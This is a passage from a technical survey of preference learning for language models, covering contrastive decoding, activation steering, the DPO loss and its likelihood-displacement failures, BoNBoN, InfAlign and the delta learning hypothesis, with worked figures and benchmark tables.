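Two results suggest that this slowdown could be reduced. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a small, fast model to propose several tokens ahead and applies the contrast only when checking them. This made contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times faster on average with 8B models, without changing its output distribution. The adaptive refusal method steers only the first few tokens, which usually determine whether the model refuses or helps. It added 2% to 5% to the time per token, while a method that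 contrasts two prompts throughout the answer doubled that time.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, found that steering 20% to 80% of tokens gave the best balance of quality and efficiency, provided the method picked positions where the model was uncertain. They steered with a model trained to predict rewards rather than a dispreferred source, so the result may not fully apply to steering away from dispreferred text. It is consistent with the finding that overriding the model's confident choices does harm.

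A simpler option is to leave decoding unchanged and put chosen and rejected examples into the prompt as text. Halloran (2026) does this in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and reports that it runs three times faster than a method that contrasts distributions at each token.

Developers can also do the extra computation once, during training. Berdoz and his co-authors ran DPO again with their steered answers as the chosen responses and ordinary samples as the rejected ones. With greedy decoding, the retrained model beat its predecessor in about 62% of comparisons on UltraFeedback and 63% on Argilla, so it kept part of the gain without the second pass. Another round of this training made the models worse.

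### Adding the difference inside the network

The same contrast works on activations, the network's intermediate numbers. For each of $N$ preference pairs, researchers run the chosen and the rejected response through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average them over the tokens of each response. The steering vector, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) defines it, is the mean difference

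$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a_i^{+} - a_i^{-} \right)$$

During generation, the software replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, the form given in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). If activations had only two components, and averaged (2, 1) for chosen responses and (1, 3) for rejected ones, the vector $v$ would be (1, −2), and steering would raise the first component and lower the second. This avoids the second pass and adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most hosted models don't allow.

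A vector computed from a single pair would be poor because it would include incidental differences. The −0.3 and −6.5 robotics answers differ in quality, but also in length and in which universities they name. Averaging over many pairs cancels the incidental differences and keeps whatever the chosen responses have in common. If chosen responses tend to be longer, the average also captures length, so activation steering can have the same length bias as a reward model.

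Chosen and rejected responses produce different activations, on average, inside the model. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) plotted these activations and found that the two groups mostly overlap but have clearly different centres. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the centres coincided. The gap was smaller for HH-RLHF, which has noisier labels. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* also gained least on that dataset.

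A clear gap between positive and negative examples doesn't guarantee good steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) built steering vectors for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the examples were and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour. The study had only one data point per behaviour and did not test the broader difference between chosen and rejected answers in a preference dataset. Vectors may also fail to carry over from one kind of text to another. According to *Sweep Less, Steer More*, earlier work that built vectors from multiple-choice answers found limited transfer to open-ended writing. The average difference between chosen and rejected activations is therefore a reasonable candidate for a steering vector, but its size alone is not evidence that adding it will improve an answer.

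## The case for training on rejected responses

Revision and most forms of steering must be repeated for every prompt. Training on rejected responses makes the correction once, in the weights, and the model then needs no extra computation to answer. Training can also use far more rejected responses than the handful that fit in a prompt. One experiment described below trained a model on about a quarter of a million.

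However, training gives a less specific correction than a rejected answer in the prompt. The rejected answer shows how the model failed on the current question, whereas a training run averages over thousands of questions and changes the model's behaviour on all of them, including those it already handled well. The case for training therefore depends on a loss that changes only the behaviour that needs correcting. DPO, the most widely used loss of this kind, does this imperfectly.

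### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that ordinary gradient descent on preference pairs can pursue the same objective as RLHF, which looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. The DPO loss follows in four steps:

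1. Solve for the best policy. It is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.)
2. Rearrange this to express the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
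3. Put that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel.
4. Replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and take the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response wins.

The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

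The third step makes the method practical because it removes $Z(x)$, a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute. The loss then needs only four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint enters this loss only through the reference model. Training compares the two models on only two responses per prompt, so it doesn't measure the KL divergence itself or how the probabilities of all other responses change.

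### What the loss does to each response

Write $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the reward that the model in training implicitly assigns to a response. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

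In each training step, one term of the gradient pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the other pushes the rejected response's down. Both terms have the same weight, which is smaller the better the model already ranks the pair. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the model ranks correctly by an implicit reward margin of 1 has a weight of 0.27, and by a margin of 3, 0.05. A pair it ranks wrongly by 1 has a weight of 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate into nonsense without this weighting.

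Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses keeps only the first term and gives it a constant weight, so it reinforces everything in the chosen text, including what the rejected text shares. DPO cancels some of the reinforcement of shared text. If both replies to the customer with the late parcel open with the same five words, the two terms cancel out on those words, and the whole update comes from the words that follow.

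Rafailov and colleagues tested this baseline by taking a model that had already been through SFT and fine-tuning it further on the chosen responses from a dataset of Reddit summaries. The model barely improved. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-N's, and on a dialogue dataset DPO matched or beat best-of-128.

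These results come from 2023 and from models of at most 6 billion parameters, so they are mainly of historical interest. The theorem that best-of-N is nearly unbeatable does not rule them out, because it compares policies at equal KL divergence and assumes an exact scorer. Best-of-128 moves at most 3.9 nats from the reference model, while a DPO model can move further. Best-of-128 also relied on a learned reward model, which had errors.

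### Sixteen rejected responses for each chosen one

If rejected responses are useful in training, more of them should help. They are also cheap, because a model can generate its own bad answers. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, built training pairs without any preference labels:

1. Fine-tune a model on good responses in the usual way.
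2. Sample 32 or 64 responses from it for each prompt.
3. Use an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that software can compare their meanings, to find and drop the samples most similar to the good response. Those may be good too.
4. Run DPO with the good response as chosen and up to sixteen of the remaining samples as rejected.

They argue that good answers to a prompt tend to resemble each other, while bad ones fail in many different ways. They turn this into a theorem about noise. Each response contributes a gradient that varies from example to example, and averaging over more examples reduces the variation. Suppose the contributions from rejected responses have three times the standard deviation of those from chosen ones, and the two are independent. One chosen response with nine rejected ones then gives as accurate a training signal as five ordinary pairs. The benefit is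 limited because extra rejected responses don't reduce the noise from the single chosen one. In this example, adding more of them can never make the signal more accurate than ten pairs would.

For HH-RLHF, Liu, Song and colleagues used Mistral-7B and 16,000 training prompts.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 40.0% |
| DPO on the dataset's own labelled pairs | 80.7% |
| DPO with 1 self-generated rejected response | 82.3% |
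| DPO with 8 | 83.7% |
| DPO with 16 | 85.5% |

Any form of DPO improves greatly on SFT, and going from one rejected response to sixteen adds another three points. On general conversation, the benefit levelled off at about eight rejected responses. School mathematics did not improve with one of the two general-purpose training sets, where the SFT model solved 38.7% of GSM8K and the models trained on self-generated rejections solved between 37.3% and 38.2%.

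One weakness of the design is that the chosen responses come from the dataset and the rejected ones from the model. DPO can lower its loss by learning to tell the two sources apart, even through differences unrelated to quality. This works well enough when the dataset's responses are better, as in most of these tests. The design also doesn't correct faults that both sources share.

### BoNBoN and the value of the worst sample

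A model can also be trained to imitate a selection method. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-N is nearly optimal at a given KL divergence. Their method, BoNBoN, trains a model to produce answers with the same probabilities as best-of-N, so that it needs one call instead of N.

The training data consist of n samples per prompt from the reference model, of which BoNBoN keeps the best and the worst. The loss has two parts:

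$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BoNBoN}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}$$

The first is ordinary imitation of the best sample, $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)]$. The second is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)} - (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}\right)^2\right]$$

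IPO, or identity preference optimization, is a relative of DPO with a squared loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, but IPO's loss has a target for the gap and penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short. The target is the last term, which is the average amount by which best-of-n widens the gap. It is 1 for two samples, 5.5 for four, and 18.2 for eight. Since n fixes the target, developers have no $\beta$ to tune.

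The size of that number explains why the worst sample is so useful. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The best of eight samples typically sits near the 92nd percentile, and best-of-8 makes such an answer about 4.4 times as likely. The worst of eight typically sits near the 8th percentile, and best-of-8 makes such an answer about 4.6 million times less likely, because it would return that answer only if the other seven were even worse. On a logarithmic scale, nearly all of the change that best-of-8 makes to the reference model is to its bad answers. Training on the best samples alone uses only the answers whose probability should rise, and by a factor of at most eight.

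With unlimited data that wouldn't matter, because imitating enough best-of-n winners also leads to the best-of-n policy. Bad answers would hardly ever appear among the winners, so the model would learn from their absence to avoid them. Training on the worst sample as well makes learning faster, because it gives the model a direct example of what to avoid.

Gui and colleagues compared the variants on dialogue and summarization, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and n = 8. Imitating only the best sample gave "only marginal improvement" over the reference model. Training with the contrast term alone used the data much better but tended to produce very long responses. The combined loss came closer to real best-of-8 than either part alone. In one comparison, a BoNBoN model generating a single answer beat the reference model about 85% of the time, while best-of-8 with an exact scorer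 would win 88.9%. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only with answers nearly twice as long on average.

Gui and colleagues report these comparisons as plots, without a table of win rates, so the exact gap between training on both samples and training on the best one is hard to state. A greater concern is that the reward model that labelled the training data also judged the results, so the experiments can't rule out reward hacking. And a copy of best-of-N inherits its dependence on the reference model. Asked whether the world is flat or round, the reference model replied that most people view it as flat. The BoNBoN model called it "flat to a great extent" before conceding that scientists disagree. (The DPO and IPO models in the same comparison gave muddled answers too.)

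Drawing eight samples for each of the 106,754 training dialogues would mean generating about 854,000 answers. Best-of-8 generates seven more answers per query than BoNBoN, so BoNBoN would save that many answers after about 122,000 queries. Training took about three hours on three GPUs.

### Training a model that will be sampled many times

BoNBoN assumes that the trained model will answer once. A developer could also use best-of-N with the trained model, and the best model for that purpose is different. If a good scorer picks from four samples, users see only the top answer, so making excellent answers more common helps even if the typical answer gets no better.

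Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove that for any procedure applied at inference, some transformation of the reward makes the usual KL-penalized objective give the right policy. Their practical version has three steps:

1. Sample 100 responses per training prompt from the reference model, and replace each reward-model score with its percentile $u$ among them.
2. Transform the percentile. For best-of-4 they use $e^{10u}$.
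3. Run reinforcement learning with the transformed reward and the usual KL penalty.

Under $e^{10u}$, moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 13,900 points, while moving it from the median to the 90th percentile adds about 8,000. Training therefore concentrates on the top end. The hundred sampled responses serve only as a scale for ranking answers, so low-scoring responses affect the policy through their ranks, not their text.

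Best-of-4 answers from these models had win rates up to 3% higher on dialogue and up to 8% higher on summarization than best-of-4 answers from the best competing method in a comparison that included BoNBoN. A larger reward model judged the answers. It agrees with human labels only about 77% of the time, so the dialogue gain is not firm evidence that people would notice a difference.

Balashankar and colleagues also reversed the transformation to protect against attackers who sample many answers and keep the most harmful. Using $-e^{-10u}$ as the reward gives the most weight to improving the worst answers, and win rates under this kind of attack rose by up to 5%. Best-of-N can't provide this protection, because an attacker with access to the model can skip the developer's selector. This is one of the better arguments for training the model on negative examples.

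### When the chosen response becomes less likely too

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, which can grow even when both log-ratios fall. Before training, both are zero and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training moves the log-ratio to −2 for the chosen response and −12 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.2, they differ by 1.0, and the loss falls to 0.313. The rejected response is now about 160,000 times less likely than before training, but the chosen one is also only about a seventh as likely. Log-ratios of +5 and −5 would give the same loss.

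The probability of the chosen response can fall even though the gradient pushes it up at every step, because the two responses share the same weights and pushing one down can lower the other. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a polite refusal 40% of the time, a blunt refusal 40% of the time and the harmful answer 20% of the time. The labeller prefers the polite refusal to the blunt one. Suppose training can change only the weight on one internal feature, strength of refusal, which is 2 in the blunt refusal, 1 in the polite refusal and 0 in the harmful answer. DPO lowers that weight, because the rejected response has more of the feature. If the weight falls by 1, the model gives the polite refusal 37% of the time, the blunt one 13% and the harmful answer 50%.

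Both responses in that pair were refusals, and training the model to prefer one over the other more than doubled the rate of harmful answers. A real model can usually do better than this because it has many features to adjust. But two responses to the same prompt often share most of their features, and the few that differ may be the wrong ones to change. Razin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Unintentional Unalignment* and named it likelihood displacement.

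A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a fault, though. The label only means that this response beat the other one. Suppose three responses are equally likely at first and have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, with $\beta$ at 1, and the dataset pairs the first two, with the second chosen. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives the chosen response a probability of 11%, down from 33%, because the third gets most of the probability. But DPO's loss doesn't include the third response, so it doesn't determine whether the lost probability goes there or to something worse.

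### Where the lost probability goes

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trace the cause to the logarithm. The loss treats the two log-probabilities symmetrically, but not the probabilities. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, lowering the rejected probability by a small amount reduces the loss four times as much as raising the chosen one by the same amount. If the rejected probability falls to 0.01 while the chosen one stays at 0.4, the ratio is forty to one. The loss also approaches zero as the rejected probability does, even if the chosen probability falls, as long as it doesn't approach zero too.

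To observe this in a language model, they trained Qwen 0.5B with DPO for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, the rejected ones faster. The combined probability of each pair also fell, so responses outside the pairs must have become more likely, since all probabilities sum to 1. Developers normally use far fewer passes, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its usual size.

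A loss in the combined probability of a pair matters only if it extends to similar answers. A particular 200-token answer might have a probability of around $10^{-87}$, and losing all of that would make no visible difference elsewhere. Cho and colleagues infer from how language models generalize that the loss probably does extend to similar answers, but they don't measure this. They have direct evidence from a toy problem with four prompts and four possible responses to each, where they could track every probability. In that problem, DPO mainly suppressed the rejected response and left some of the responses outside the pairs too likely.

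Gui and colleagues observed that contrastive training shifts probability towards very long responses. This is more informative for real text because it shows where some of the probability goes, and a user would notice the change. It is also a reason to check whether a model's answers have become longer after DPO before crediting a higher win rate to better content.

Xu and colleagues (2024) had shown earlier that both probabilities can fall together. They attributed this to DPO learning from a fixed dataset and never sampling from the model during training, while Cho and colleagues attribute it to the form of the loss. The two explanations are compatible, because the loss allows the drift and, without fresh samples, nothing in the data corrects it.

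### Repairs and their measured effect

The simplest repair, which Pang and colleagues (2024) and others proposed, adds an imitation term for the chosen response, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$. BoNBoN also controls its contrast term this way, but its two terms have the same target policy, whereas in DPO the two terms compete. At the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.05 at the start and less as the model learns the pair, while the imitation term keeps a weight of 1. Training on the chosen response is therefore almost pure supervised fine-tuning. In the Qwen experiment, this training drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference.

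DPO-Positive (DPOP), from Pal and colleagues (2024), subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. With log-ratios of −2 and −12 and a penalty strength of 5, the penalty is 1.0, which exactly cancels the gap and leaves the loss at 0.693. DPOP stops the chosen response's probability from falling but adds no extra pressure to raise it. In the toy problem, the probability of one chosen response ended close to its starting value.

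Cho and colleagues propose a third repair, Bounded DPO (BDPO), which limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. Where DPO has the rejected response's probability under the model in training, BDPO has a mixture of that probability and the one under the reference model:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$$

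With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture never drops below half of the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected response further soon does little to reduce the loss. When the log-ratios are −2 for the chosen response and −12 for the rejected one, the mixture limits the rejected term to −0.69. The BDPO loss then rises from 0.693 to 0.761, whereas the DPO loss fell to 0.313. To reduce the BDPO loss by much, training has to raise the probability of the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a share $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, an update for one pair can still lower the probability of the chosen response in another.

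The table compares the repairs on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, for example about format or length. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5, and the figures are percentages.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with imitation term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
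| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the next best method in every column. The ranking is plausible but unproven, because Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a single IFEval score has a margin of error of nearly four points. The other two fixes each did slightly worse than plain DPO in one column. Plain DPO also improved on the SFT model, which scored 23.0 on IFEval at 0.5B. At least on these tests, therefore, displacement doesn't stop DPO from working, and fixing it brings a modest gain.

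The setting $\lambda$ also controls how much the rejected response counts. At 1, BDPO is the same as DPO, and at 0 the rejected response has no effect on training. A value of 0.5 worked best on both benchmarks, which fits the view that rejected responses are useful in training but DPO gives them too much weight. Researchers disagree about how much rejected responses contribute.

Developers can change the data instead of the loss. Gui and colleagues got much better results from response pairs sampled from their own reference model than from the pairs supplied with the datasets, even though the model was weak. If developers sample again after each round of training, a response that has wrongly gained probability will probably appear in the samples, and a scorer can then mark it as rejected. This requires a reward model and repeated sampling, which DPO was meant to avoid, and it doesn't always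 work. When Berdoz and his co-authors retrained a model on their own steered answers, the first round improved the model and the second made it worse.

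## Whether rejected responses carry information that chosen ones lack

When a best-of-16 system discards fifteen answers, the user loses nothing if the system treats its scores as final and does no further work on that prompt. But if it samples again for the same prompt, it can't use the failed attempts to guide the new ones. On the next prompt, it starts from the same reference model, which is prone to the same mistakes. A developer who later wants to train the model has only the chosen answers and no rejected ones to contrast them with.

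### The loss in bits

Information theory puts an upper limit on the loss. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Before scoring, any of the N samples could be the best, so identifying the best gives $\log_2 N$ bits. A full ranking is one of $N!$ possible orders, so it gives $\log_2 N!$ bits.

| Samples | Best only | Best and worst | Full ranking |
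|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 7.9 | 44 |

A full ranking of sixteen samples contains about 44 bits of information if every order is equally likely. Best-of-N keeps only the top sample and discards about 40 of those bits, while a method that stores the best and worst samples as a preference pair discards about 36.

This count leaves out the text of the rejected responses, and mostly it should, because the reference model could produce more text like it at any time. The new information is the scorer's judgments. If the scorer is a reward model that developers still have, they can regenerate discarded judgments with only some computation, but they can't recover judgments made by a person.

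A ranking also leaves out the size of the gaps between scores. The best robotics answer scored 3.2 points above the next, while the two worst were only 1.3 points apart. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that algorithms that use these gaps can learn at a faster statistical rate than DPO, provided the gaps are accurate.

That proviso is the main reason why the real gain from keeping everything is far below 40 bits. The limit assumes that every comparison is right. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. If a comparison matches the human verdict with probability $p$, and both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, it carries

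$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about that verdict. This comes to 0.07 bits at 65% and 0.28 at 80%. Much of a full ranking also consists of close calls, such as which of sixteen answers is ninth and which is tenth, and scorers make most of their mistakes on those. The mistakes aren't independent either. A reward model that favours length will favour it in all 120 pairs.

Ranking sixteen answers by length would also supply 44 bits, so the number of bits doesn't measure how useful the discarded judgments are. Their usefulness depends on what a model can learn from a rejected answer, and two papers from 2025 give nearly opposite accounts of that.

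### Two weak answers and a stronger model

Geng and colleagues propose that a model in preference training learns from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, which they call the delta. If they are right, a pair can improve a model that already writes better answers than either response. To test this, they removed from UltraFeedback every response written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by imitating the chosen responses (SFT) or by DPO on the pairs, and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

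| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the better response of each pair lowered the 8B model's score by 7.8 points, while DPO on the same pairs raised it by 0.6. The comparison is partly unfair because DPO's loss, unlike SFT's, ties the model to a reference model. DPO's small gain over the original model is more relevant than its lead over SFT.

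A toy experiment shows the effect more clearly. It defines quality as the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averages 5.9 such sections per response.

| Training | Sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
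| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Every response in the DPO data had fewer sections than the model wrote before training, yet the trained model wrote 81, with nearly every word as its own heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to about one, and pairs with no difference left it almost unchanged, so the direction of the difference caused the change. Training on pairs can therefore overshoot, because a pair shows the direction of a change but not where it should stop.

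The effect is much weaker for ordinary quality. In the cleanest test of the hypothesis on real tasks, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then used its answers as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. The chosen responses were therefore no better than what the 8B model already wrote, although some of the rejected ones may have been better. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average by 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

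### Matching Tülu 3

The large gains come from a full-scale test. The Allen Institute for AI built the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, by having GPT-4o score responses from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts and 8B starting model but used no judge. They took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in its family.

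| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | (several models) | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matches Tülu 3's own despite its low cost. Its chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is weaker than the starting model on average but beats it on seven of the eleven benchmarks, including MATH, where it scores 63.1 against 31.2. About two thirds of the total gain comes from MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, and Qwen 2.5 3B was ahead on all three, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better model. The result for Qwen 1.5B is better evidence for the hypothesis. That model solves only 66.2% of GSM8K, but training on its answers raised the student from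 76.0% to 79.8%.

Later work on reasoning models has found a similar pattern. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B to imitate a 7B model's solutions, which made it worse. DPO with those solutions as the chosen responses and a 3B model's as the rejected ones improved it about as much as DPO on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 with verified answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, reports that more SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B hurt the model, but that the same traces became useful again when paired with worse ones.

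### Why subtracting one weak teacher from another can work

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a hidden vector $\theta^*$ determines its true yes-or-no label. The student and the two teachers are vectors too. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. The cosine of that angle is 0.81 at 80% accuracy, 0.59 at 70% and 0.31 at 60%.

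For each input, training raises the student's log-probability for the better teacher's label and lowers it for the worse teacher's. If the teachers agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. With teachers at 70% and 60%, this difference has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 along the truth. It would be positive however poor both teachers were, as long as one was better. Imitating the 70% teacher, by contrast, would draw an 80% student towards a vector further from the truth than its own.

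The subtraction also leaves behind the errors the teachers don't share, and these do harm if they line up with the student's own errors. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the three cosines, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the part of each unit vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. With a suitable learning rate and number of steps, training improves the student with high probability if

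$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. For an 80% student with teachers at 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten teacher pairs satisfy the condition once $d$ exceeds 2,000. Even then, developers have to stop training before the teachers' errors build up.

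This explains how a model could surpass both of its teachers, but the nine-in-ten figure assumes the teachers' errors are drawn at random, and two language models from the same family don't differ at random.

### What else differs between two models

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out what happens when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Take any stylistic trait, such as bullet points, that appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and $p_r$ of the smaller one's. Someone who looks only at that trait can then identify the chosen response with accuracy

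$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen responses come from a larger model that uses bullet points in 80% of its responses, and the rejected ones from a smaller model that uses them in 30%. Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing at random when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't reduce this accuracy, and DPO can lower its loss by learning to favour bullet points. If many models supply both the chosen and the rejected responses, the model that uses bullet points more will have written the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so bullet points predict the choice less reliably.

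In experiments by Curci and colleagues, the original preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which came from many models and a judge, raised the model's average score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Geng and colleagues, however, had found that for the 7B model in the same series, data from a single pair of Qwen models did as well as the original data (55.0 against 54.8). They had picked that pair because it worked best on Tülu, whereas Curci and colleagues averaged over several pairs, some of which differed much more in size. The two studies also trained models of different sizes. Both results could be right, in which case the method works with a well-chosen pair of models and is unreliable otherwise.

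Some of the unwanted differences matter more than style. After Tülu was trained to prefer Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's, its average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the pairs favored the less resistant model. Training on Tülu 3's own data also lowered resistance, but only to 79.1.

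The discarded samples of a best-of-N system largely avoid this problem because they come from the same model and prompt as the winner. A trait can distinguish the winner from the losers only if the scorer rewards it or it correlates with quality. The differences can still reflect the scorer's biases, but not the habits of a second model.

### The case that the chosen response dominates

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the chosen responses largely determine how well DPO works and that the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect. They start from a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi^+$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi^-$, it is

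$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the DExperts steering rule, with $1/\beta$ in place of $\alpha$ and whole responses in place of tokens. Pan and colleagues point out that if two sets of rejected responses differ only where chosen responses are rare, the ratio can be nearly the same for both, and so can the trained model.

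They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model Geng and colleagues used. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. The table gives the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The last column is the average score on AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mean of five benchmarks |
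|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.0 |
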